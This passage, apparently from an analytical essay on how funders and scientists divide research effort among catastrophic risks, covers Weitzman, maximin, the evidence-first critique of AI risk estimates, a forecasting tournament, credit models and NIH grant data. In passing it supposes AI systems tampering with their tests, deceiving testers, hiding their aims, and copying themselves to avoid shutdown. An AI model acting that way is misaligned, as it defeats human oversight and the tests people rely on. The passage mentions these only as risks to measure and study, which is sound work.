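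Weitzman's answer was to judge each case by how much people know about it. Astronomers have tracked asteroids and counted past collisions, so they can establish that the probability of a large impact is very small. Climate scientists have no earlier case of so much greenhouse gas entering the air so quickly. Weitzman put the chance of 20 °C of warming within about two centuries at 1%, and called this roughly 10,000 times the chance of an impact of the size that occurs once in a hundred million years. His own figures give a ratio of 5,000, but the 1% is a much bigger problem, since he described it as a crude estimate not based on hard science. Nordhaus also objected that Weitzman had derived it by averaging the upper limits of 22 studies without first combining their evidence.

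Weitzman's answer is reasonable, but it ranks dangers by probability, as someone using expected loss would. His theorem is therefore more useful as a warning against ignoring tails than as a way to divide a budget. Nordhaus reached a similar view in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), where he found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

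The theorem also gives a reason to fund research. If ignorance fattens the tail, observations that reduce ignorance are valuable because they thin it. Conte and Kelly describe a model in which planners learn about the climate from each year's temperatures. At first the planners cut emissions more than they would if they knew the climate's true sensitivity, but within a few decades they have learned enough to thin the tail considerably and ease the cuts. This works only if the evidence arrives before the harm becomes irreversible, and slow processes such as deep-ocean warming give less warning.

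### Precautionary and maximin rules

When nobody can estimate the probabilities, some people would avoid using them and follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule gives a reason to fund research only if the research would make the worst outcome less bad. In the earlier example of a 5% chance of losing 1,000 units and a 50% chance of losing 20, a project that cut the 5% chance to 2% would leave the worst outcome at a loss of 1,000, so maximin gives no reason to fund it. But a funder following maximin would spend the whole budget on a project that reduced the loss from 1,000 to 900, even if one dollar would remove the other risk entirely.

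A research community that followed maximin would favor work that limits damage, such as food reserves or ways to shut down a failing system, over work that makes disaster less likely. It would also have to redirect its budget whenever someone described a worse disaster, however far-fetched. Maximin is better suited to deciding whether to create a danger at all, as long as holding back could not also lead to a terrible outcome.

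Precautionary rules are less extreme. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. For research, this means a field shouldn't wait for proof of a danger before studying it, but the rule doesn't settle how much study is enough. Stronger versions require whoever creates a danger to show that it is acceptably small, which would shift much of the research effort and its cost to them.

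### Tiny probabilities and mid-range risks

Giving extreme outcomes unlimited weight leads to absurd budgets that hardly anyone accepts. Nordhaus imagined an asteroid that might destroy humanity but could be deflected for $10 trillion. If the possible loss of welfare has no limit, society should pay even if the chance of impact is one in 10^20 or far smaller.

Analysts can ignore every probability below some cut-off, but the result then depends on how they describe the danger. A 10% risk split into a million equally likely scenarios becomes a million risks of one in ten million, and an analyst using a cut-off of one in a million would ignore them all. Nordhaus suggested a more useful test in an example about earthquakes. Suppose planners keep buildings 100 metres from a fault when they consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% yearly chance. They can repeat the analysis with cut-offs of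 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance soon stops changing, the extreme tail doesn't matter to the decision, but if it keeps growing, the planners have to decide how much weight the tail deserves.

Mid-range risks mostly avoid this problem. With welfare of −1/c, people would give up 5% of their consumption to remove a 5% risk of a disaster that would roughly halve consumption. To justify the same sacrifice, a one-in-a-billion disaster would have to cut consumption to about a fifty-millionth of its present level. Economists have seen national output halve, but nobody could survive on a fifty-millionth of present consumption. The case for acting on the one-in-a-billion risk therefore depends on how the formula treats consumption near zero, where people disagree most. It also depends on a probability estimate that is probably unreliable, since the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind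 it is usually well above one in a billion.

The worst outcomes of a mid-range risk can deserve extra weight. A 5% chance of losing half of consumption is an average loss of 2.5%, but people with this welfare formula would pay 4.8% of their consumption to avoid it. For a 5% chance of losing nine-tenths, the average loss is 4.5%, and they would pay 31%. A funder can include this in an ordinary expected-loss calculation by measuring harm as lost welfare rather than lost money, without treating any loss as infinitely bad.

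## The view that evidence should come before effort

Any expected-loss calculation needs a probability, even one that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. People who hold the evidence-first view think that for some dangers nobody has a probability worth using. Experiments usually expose a wrong scientific hypothesis, but a guess about an unprecedented disaster can stay wrong for decades while researchers and funding are allocated based on it. Under the expected-loss rule, a probability that is ten times too high leads to a budget ten times too large, which draws researchers away from problems on which they could have made measurable progress. The guesses also tend to come from people who already work on the danger, few of whom would do so if they thought it negligible.

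### Counting, theory and judgement

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument about AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Existential risks are risks of human extinction or permanent collapse. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting these risks may be useful to academics and companies, and object only to governments relying on the forecasts. They argue that a government owes people a justification when it limits their freedom, so forecasters must be able to explain any probability used to support such a policy. They consider three ways a forecaster could do this.

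People usually estimate risks by induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class always involves some intuition, but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Low estimates are open to the same objection. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but would describe present systems rather than the future ones that worry people.

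A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory, as with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, while data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the human brain, but even if they are right, their estimates cannot be used to predict whether people could control the result.

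Narayanan and Kapoor regard an estimate based on judgement alone, without induction or deduction, as a made-up number. This goes too far, because partial evidence can make some numbers unreasonable without supporting an exact one. If trained systems often tampered with their tests, for example, one would have reason to raise one's estimate of the risk, though no formula would determine by how much. Their objections to induction and deduction are much stronger, and rule out the precision possible for asteroid risks.

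### Whether a track record can help

Forecasters who can't explain a number might ask people to trust it because their earlier forecasts were accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and that track records can't reveal a habit of overestimating rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for one to be 95% confident that the better forecaster would get the better score under the logarithmic rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, each would have to make about a trillion.

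These numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, mostly about events that aren't rare, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 would be enough. An extreme error is even easier to detect. If someone correctly gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will.

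Researchers do have large sets of resolved questions. EconoTimes, in *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), reported on an analysis of about a million of them. Forecasts generally matched how often events occurred but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Researchers can therefore, in principle, detect whether forecasters overestimate rare events. It is harder to determine whether a good record on other subjects is evidence of accuracy about AI.

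Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect inflated estimates. People often enter AI research because they think the technology is powerful, and among safety researchers a high estimate can signal commitment. The logarithmic scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to err on the high side. This last point is less damaging than it looks, because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible, and that average is the correct figure to use in an expected-loss calculation. Someone who thinks 0.02% and 2% equally plausible should report about 1%.

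They set aside reasons why the risk might be underestimated, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That position is reasonable for a ban but less persuasive for a research budget, because funding research restricts nobody and underestimating a risk can do as much harm as overestimating it.

### What the forecasting tournament found

The most careful attempt to forecast these risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reported the forecasts of 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-run predictions, and the rest were mostly specialists in the dangers concerned. They forecast alone, then in groups, and could earn money for persuading others.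 The median answers for the period to 2100 were far apart:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI specialists) | 0.38% |

The AI specialists also disagreed with one another. A quarter of them put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, and a quarter at 12% or more.

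The Forecasting Research Institute reported that months of argument changed few minds. The format may be partly to blame. Some participants said that written comments among near-strangers were a poor way to settle hard questions, and 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists also weren't a representative sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a leading danger.

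Two other findings support the sceptics. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as evidence about each danger. And in a related survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who knew more about probability or had already thought about the risks.

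In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more intensive exercise, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In it, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spent eight weeks studying and debating the issue. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about opinion in general. But the gap persisted even though each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain it.

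Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 88% for the worried and 90% for the sceptics. They also gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% and 30%. They disagreed mainly about how fast the danger would arrive, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

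Some of the tournament's short-run questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the 172 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups had been too optimistic about climate technology. Specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

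Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer the superforecasters' lower estimates, because that advice relied on earlier research that found domain experts less accurate. Individual participants did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, though the median of many participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. Most importantly, short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risk. The specialists' better record on AI progress is some reason to trust them about timing, but it doesn't show that they are right about what would follow.

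AI may soon make forecasts much easier to produce, but that may not solve this problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how far this success extends to other kinds of forecast. These include conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another. A funder needs them to estimate how far a programme would lower a risk.

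### Resilience as the alternative

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that governments adopt AI policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. With Rishi Bommasani, they have since developed a broader position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). The "missing quadrant" is the position of taking seriously both AI's power to transform society and the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They think many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics recognize that power but overlook the bottlenecks, while defenders of existing institutions see the bottlenecks but underrate the technology.

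They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They would respond by studying how to make trials faster without making them less safe. They regard alignment as only one defence against AI's risks, and resilience as the most neglected.

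*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) explains the appeal of resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons could work because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Restricting access might give society a few months, after which it depends on its other defences. When the internet brought new kinds of attack, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and distributed fixes faster. Hospitals, schools and power grids now need similar help. To defend against biological attack, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA more strictly.

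These measures would be useful even if attackers never used AI, so people can start on them without agreeing on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect them because they require many agencies to cooperate, whereas the executive alone can order restrictions on companies. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes a similar imbalance, with detailed plans for building and aligning AI but little about preparing society for it. Both claims are impressions, unsupported by a count of research effort.

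The examples mostly concern people misusing AI. Resilience should also give some protection against a misaligned system, which would also need computers, money or materials to do harm. But defenders improve by studying attacks they have noticed and survived. Such study is harder if a system hides its aims or the first failure is irreversible. Resilience also costs money, so a funder choosing between hospital security and alignment research still has to judge how much harm each would prevent.

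### Letting scientists choose, and the risk of starting too early

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a more general reason not to steer researchers. He compared science to many people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. A supervisor can't plan the work, because nobody knows in advance where the pieces go. The helpers do best when they can see one another's work, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. Scientists make their work visible to one another by publishing. Each scientist knows their own skills and the nearby problems better than a planner could, and an official who sends them to work on a danger overrides that knowledge.

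Polanyi added a story from January 1945, when he and Bertrand Russell were on a BBC radio panel. Someone asked what practical uses the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. Seven months later, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Polanyi took this as a sign of how poorly anyone can direct science towards practical results. It also shows that eminent thinkers outside a project can miss a danger that is very near.

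Polanyi's argument is strongest for discoveries that scientists value for their own sake. The scientists he describes judge work by its plausibility, importance to science and originality, not by how much harm it prevents. They could therefore coordinate well and still leave an important but dull safety problem unsolved. A funder can keep much of what Polanyi valued by reserving money for a subject and letting researchers choose the problems within it.

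The worry about starting too early is that nobody can prepare for a technology whose form is unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about an industrial world, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Some early alignment research had this problem because it assumed that AI would pursue a goal its designers had written out explicitly, whereas modern systems acquire their behaviour through training. The worry has less force now that researchers can experiment on capable systems, but it still applies to work on much more advanced ones.

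### Replies to the evidence-first view

A funder who refuses to use a probability still has to divide researchers and money among risks. Posner's test for neglect, once corrected for addressability (how much work can reduce the risk), can be used to calculate the probability at which any given budget would make sense. Supporters of the evidence-first view can fairly answer that the funder never believed that number. But basing the budget on past habit is no better justified than basing it on a rough estimate.

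Narayanan and Kapoor's own test also favours low estimates. If a policy must be worthwhile even when the risk is negligible, a measure can fail because it is slightly worse than doing nothing at a risk of 0.1%, even if it is far better at 10%. One reader asked them whether policies should also have to help if the risk is high. The reader also pointed out that they confidently expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can estimate that risk.

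Stating probabilities also makes disagreement visible. Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, argued in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that probabilities let people see who has been right about AI progress, and that they complement tools such as scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI catastrophe at only 15%. They cite this as evidence that people interpret the same number very differently, but the number also showed how much danger Khan considered compatible with optimism.

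A wide range of probability estimates can still be enough for a decision. Suppose a $1 billion programme would remove 1% of the risk of a disaster costing $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The programme is worth the money if the disaster's probability is above 0.1%. The tournament's median estimates of extinction from AI, 0.38% and 3%, are both above that threshold, so the two groups could approve the programme without agreeing on the probability. When two projects reduce the same risk, the probability cancels out of the comparison, and the better project is the one that removes more of the risk per dollar.

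Disagreement about probability matters more when comparing different risks. If another danger is as harmful and as addressable as AI but has a probability of 0.1%, AI deserves more effort by either group's estimate. If the other danger's probability is 1%, the answer depends on which group is right. Analysts can still work with such disagreement. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), for example, treats the tournament's forecasts as the best available guide to future biological disasters, while acknowledging that specialists and superforecasters differ substantially. All these calculations also need an estimate of how much the work would achieve, and an evidence-first critic can object that this estimate is as speculative as the probability.

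Some work also has to begin before the evidence is complete. Let w be the chance that work done now will still be relevant when the danger arrives, and s the chance that work started later will finish in time. If both require the same resources and would be equally effective, starting now is better when w is larger than s. A detailed safety plan for a machine nobody has designed has a low w, so waiting makes sense unless warning will come very late. Training researchers has a higher w because their skills transfer, and a lower s because a doctorate takes years. Researchers also have to record how systems behave as it happens, because nobody can collect a missing record later.

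### What would settle the dispute

In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, the sceptics and the worried group looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair of participants, though some shifts would be larger. To illustrate how informative the better questions were, the institute describes a worried person whose estimate would fall from 25% to 6.2% after a finding with a 20% chance of occurring, and otherwise rise to 29.7%.

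The sceptics mostly discounted theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities or of AI seeking power, while the worried group cared more about the progress of alignment research. A research programme that tested only one of these would probably leave many people in the other group unconvinced.

Kapoor and colleagues also want direct tests, including tests of whether AI can automate AI research. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve. The Forecasting Research Institute now repeats questions to the same panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how panelists returned to a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeated forecasts can show whether evidence brings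 the two sides' views closer together. In 2030, when more of the tournament's questions have answers, the institute can also check whether forecasters who were more accurate over five to eight years tend to share a particular view of extinction risk.

Better forecasts won't settle who should bear the burden of proof, but decisions about research budgets may not require settling it. Several of the sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying. The expected-loss rule justifies very different budgets for those two probabilities, but if present spending is below both budgets, the rule supports increasing it in either case. People who accept this still have to work out which research would lower the risk.

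## The view that incentives inside science must change first

Even if everyone agreed that a mid-range risk deserved more research, individual scientists would still have to choose to work on it. Too few can end up doing so when their colleagues consider the topic speculative, even if many of them privately think it is important. Supporters of the incentives view therefore want to start by changing how scientists earn posts, grants and credit.

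Philosophers and economists have tested this idea with models of scientists who care only about credit. Some of the models give encouraging results.

### When credit divides labour well

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, considered the eighteenth-century dispute between the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and Lavoisier's new chemistry. Suppose the evidence gives the phlogiston theory a probability of 51% and the new chemistry 49%, until an experiment reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the more probable theory, the whole profession switches theories as soon as the news spreads. Before and after the switch, nobody develops the other theory, though it is almost as likely to be right.

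Ambition can produce a better result. Suppose there are 100 chemists, and those who back the correct theory share the credit equally. If they all work on phlogiston, each can expect 0.51% of the credit, while one who switched to the new chemistry could expect 49%. Chemists therefore keep switching until 51 work on phlogiston and 49 on the new chemistry, when each expects 1%. *The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011) argues more generally that individual rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for group rationality.

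In 2003 the philosopher Michael Strevens made a similar case for the priority rule, the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Society gains little when a second team discovers the same thing, so researchers should lean towards the project most likely to succeed, and the priority rule encourages them to do so.

These results require scientists to know how many people work on each project and how its chance of success depends on that number. Few researchers deciding whether to enter a new field of risk research have this knowledge. On the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg reports that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models qualitatively changed how the models behaved.

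Credit must also match the value of the work. Take the two equally addressable risks from the discussion of expected loss, a 5% chance of losing 1,000 units and a 50% chance of losing 20, and suppose that 66 researchers could work on either. With logarithmic returns, the best division is 55 on the first and 11 on the second. But suppose colleagues credit work on a danger only if the danger appears, and that the total credit, C, is the same for both. Someone working on risk i, along with n_i − 1 others, then expects

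p_i × C / n_i.

Researchers move until the two values are equal, which leaves 6 people on the first risk and 60 on the second. A researcher who then moved from the second risk to the first would prevent about 46 times as much loss as they would by staying, but would expect less credit. Restoring the best division would require work on the first risk to earn 50 times as much credit when the danger appears. Real researchers also publish papers about dangers that never appear, so the actual distortion is probably smaller.

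Competition can increase the distortion. Lecture slides on innovation in *The Economics of Science* (Myers, 2024) describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu with two technologies, one that sells now and one that will sell only if demand changes. A scientist who improves the second profits only if demand changes and no rival has overtaken them by then. If a rival has overtaken them, society still benefits from the improvement because the rival builds on it. If each improvement raises quality by 20% and a rival has a 50% chance of overtaking, by the model's formulas an improvement to the second technology is worth 2.2 times as much to society as to the scientist. At an 80% chance, it is worth 5.8 times as much. Someone who studies a danger that has not yet arrived is in much the same position as that scientist.

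### Followers, mavericks and slow news

Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon's 2009 model represents a subject as a landscape in which each point is a research approach and its height is the importance of what researchers would find there. Scientists start at random points and explore, and the model doesn't assume they know which approaches are promising. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have taken, and "mavericks" avoid them. If there are too many followers, the community may settle on a low hill and never find a higher one, though mavericks can waste effort on approaches that yield little.

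The model is more useful for explaining neglected approaches than neglected dangers. Height represents importance to science, and research that would prevent much harm may score low on that measure. In most such models, even mavericks can move only to neighbouring points, so they would be slow to reach an unfamiliar danger.

Kevin Zollman's 2010 model concerns how quickly results spread among scientists. Scientists choose between two methods without knowing which succeeds more often, and learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Suppose a new method works 55% of the time and the old one 50%. A laboratory that tries the new method ten times has a 26% chance of four or fewer successes. If everyone hears of such a result and abandons the new method, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If five laboratories each made ten attempts before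 sharing results, the chance that all five would have four or fewer successes is about one in 800.

Zollman's historical example was stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and it did not regain support until the 1980s. This is a problem for Polanyi's view that researchers do best when they can all see one another's work. But limiting communication also slows agreement on the better method, which could be harmful if the danger is close.

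### Cold and hot searches

The philosopher of science Adrian Currie applies these ideas to extreme risks in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*. He distinguishes "cold" searches, which methodically examine solutions close to what researchers already expect, from "hot" searches, which jump to distant ones. A community can search widely even if each member is cautious, as long as the members start far apart.

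Currie thinks modern science mostly rewards cold searches. Reviewers favour projects with definite goals and likely results, which makes open-ended work hard to fund. The head of a large laboratory who pursues a strange idea also risks the jobs of junior staff. The best-regarded journals usually publish work at the core of one discipline, so people who combine several may publish in less prestigious places. A scientist can also lose standing by taking a radical idea seriously, and some critics suspect similar caution in climate assessments. Only three or four percent of British doctoral students will get a permanent university post, so they have good reason to avoid risky projects.

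Currie argues that extreme risks, especially from new technology, need a different approach. They are unprecedented, so there is little data on them, and they involve systems that are hard to study in isolation. An extreme solar flare, for example, would knock out satellites and disrupt trade, transport and politics, which would then affect one another. Researchers also don't know which dangers count as extreme risks.

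Currie therefore proposes a "well-adapted" science, in which incentives encourage the kind of work that a problem requires. This differs from Kitcher's later ideal of a "well-ordered" science, in which society chooses research questions by weighing what people want to know against the costs. A science could choose the right questions and still answer them badly because its scientists had incentives to do other work.

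The argument is informal, and Currie calls the list of causes speculative. Cold searches are also more useful than the argument implies, since astronomers find dangerous asteroids by methodically scanning the sky. In AI, thinking of a new way a system could deceive its testers might take a hot search, but finding out how often systems do so would take hundreds of similar experiments.

Some evidence supports parts of Currie's account. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened in research fields after eminent life scientists died early. The scientists' collaborators published less in the field, and outsiders published markedly more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their articles were unusually likely to be highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge a field's leader while that person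 was alive.

Job security also seems to matter. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered hypothetical grants of randomly varied size and length to a nationally representative sample of academic researchers. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. A funder who wants junior researchers to study an uncertain danger may therefore have to offer them secure jobs as well as longer grants. However, answers about hypothetical grants are weaker evidence than real choices.

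The remedies Currie mentions include grants for exploratory research, journals such as *PLOS ONE* that publish any methodologically sound result, and trials of new ways to allocate funding. Currie wants these trials to include safety nets for scientists whose livelihoods they put at risk.

### What it costs to move a scientist

The best evidence on how scientists respond to money comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Most applicants can propose almost any project within the agency's broad mission. The NIH also issues requests for applications, which earmark money for particular subjects. Officials use these requests to fill gaps, and one head of the National Institute of Mental Health said they also supported risky work that might fare badly in ordinary review.

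In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to change the direction of a scientist's research. For each of 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a request, Myers recorded whether the scientist applied and measured how closely the scientist's earlier papers resembled the request, giving more weight to rare topics that appeared in both. On average, a scientist had about a one in 1,800 chance of applying to a given request. Large sums attract competitors, which deters some applicants and makes the effect of money look smaller than it is. Myers therefore estimated how many competitors each scientist would expect, and compared the effects of money and similarity while holding that number constant.

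To move a scientist by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) of similarity, the NIH would have to offer an estimated four times as much money. The abstract of an early draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year and called the change "qualitatively small". For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. A 1% rise in expected funding changes similarity by only about 0.1%.

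Most of the interest in a request came from the few scientists already working close to its subject. The American Economic Association's research summary *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Earmarked grants can still be good value. Myers found that the scientists who pursued them seemed to be more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost. Winners also tended to keep their new direction, so a funder might not have to pay for the move repeatedly. But the estimates apply to requests on the scale the NIH used at the time. A much larger programme would probably have to recruit scientists whose work was further from its subject.

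These findings only partly support the incentives view. Scientists may stay with their present subject because of how colleagues award credit, but also because they lack the skills for another, prefer the one they have, or own expensive equipment for it. In biomedicine, a single instrument often costs more than $100,000. Extra credit for work on a danger would not give scientists the skills they lack. Switching may be easier in AI, where the same computers and programming skills serve many topics, but Myers's figures are for biomedicine.

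Funders can make it easier for scientists to change research areas by paying for training and collaboration. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) models how scientists shift their attention between areas. The effort of learning a new area shaped those shifts, and collaborators mattered more as scientists moved further from their specialty. Funders could also recruit students before they specialize.

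Even when applicants accept the money, their research may change less than their proposals. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared project descriptions with the resulting papers in European Union and NIH programmes. Funding policy clearly changed the projects that the agencies supported, but it changed the papers less. A funder who counts projects with "risk" in the title could therefore overestimate how much the research has changed.

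### How research on global catastrophes grew

Research on global catastrophes has grown rapidly, which counts against the strongest form of the incentives view, that such research would struggle to grow without reform. Jehn and colleagues reviewed 3,437 documents and found growth from around 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Not all of the documents are mainly about catastrophic risk, but a separate collection that researchers checked by hand shows the same trend.

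To see what the field studies, Jehn and colleagues linked documents that cited the same sources and used software to sort them into clusters. After they removed irrelevant clusters, ten remained, containing 1,105 documents. About a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI, with climate change close behind. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, and asteroids and ecosystem collapse hardly appear.

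Part of this pattern comes from the search, since specialists had studied nuclear war for decades before anyone used the phrase "global catastrophic risk". Jehn and colleagues suggest that asteroids are missing because research has shown that a large impact is unlikely soon. They find the gap on ecosystems more surprising, although ecologists also have their own large literature. They link the field's attention to AI with the interests of its early scholars.

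The growth happened partly outside ordinary academic careers. Many of the most prolific authors worked at a few institutes devoted to catastrophic risk, and authors in the United States and Britain wrote about 60% of the publications. Jehn and colleagues found no journal clearly focused on the field. Much of the technical work on advanced AI appears on web forums, so some researchers evidently work without credit from journals. A few donors and institutes can apparently create a research community before universities change how they hire, though it may remain small and hard for outsiders to join.

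### Crowding into fashionable risks

Credit can also draw too many researchers to one risk. In the example with 66 researchers, suppose the second risk becomes famous and work on it earns ten times as much credit, though neither risk has changed. At the new balance, fewer than one researcher would remain on the first risk.

The shift towards pandemic research in 2020 may be a real example. Jehn and colleagues cite a study of a similar shift across the life sciences, where papers on COVID-19 multiplied and those on all other topics declined. Funders can also respond to events. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, the US Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a request that also covered many other pathogens, so the money did not all go to the disease in the news.

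A shift towards a danger in the news can be justified, because an outbreak makes research on it more urgent. It becomes crowding when researchers keep joining the field even though their work would now prevent more harm elsewhere. Switching fields is hard, which gives some protection against this. Myers notes in the slides on Acemoglu's model that getting stuck in a field is useful if the field later turns out to matter. Reforms that made switching easier would help researchers respond to a neglected danger, but could also lead them to leave less fashionable fields faster.

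The high average citation count for AI safety papers fits a crowded field better than a neglected one, but it is not conclusive. A better test would follow applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant to study a particular danger. If the winners later had worse careers despite the money, that would be evidence that the profession penalizes the subject. If they had better careers, the grant itself might be the reason, so researchers would also need to compare them with people who narrowly won grants of the same size on ordinary topics.

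New doctoral students would provide another test because they have few specialized skills to lose. If they avoid studying a danger as much as established scientists do, the difficulty of switching fields can't be the main reason, and poor career prospects become a more likely one. Researchers could also compare how many people enter a field after heavy news coverage that contains no new evidence with how many enter after specialists revise their estimate of the risk. A strong response to coverage alone would suggest crowding. The same danger could attract too few people before a disaster and too many afterwards, so any such study would need to begin before the disaster.

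## Asteroid detection and whether a legal target brings money

Governments did not fund asteroid searches early or generously, even though the evidence was good and the remedy was clear. Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits decades ahead, and engineers can push a small one off course if they have enough warning. No industry profits from leaving the danger alone. Yet the United States, which now pays for most of the world's searching, had no sustained programme until 1998, 18 years after scientists first made a strong case that an impact caused a mass extinction.

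### From a theory about dinosaurs to a law

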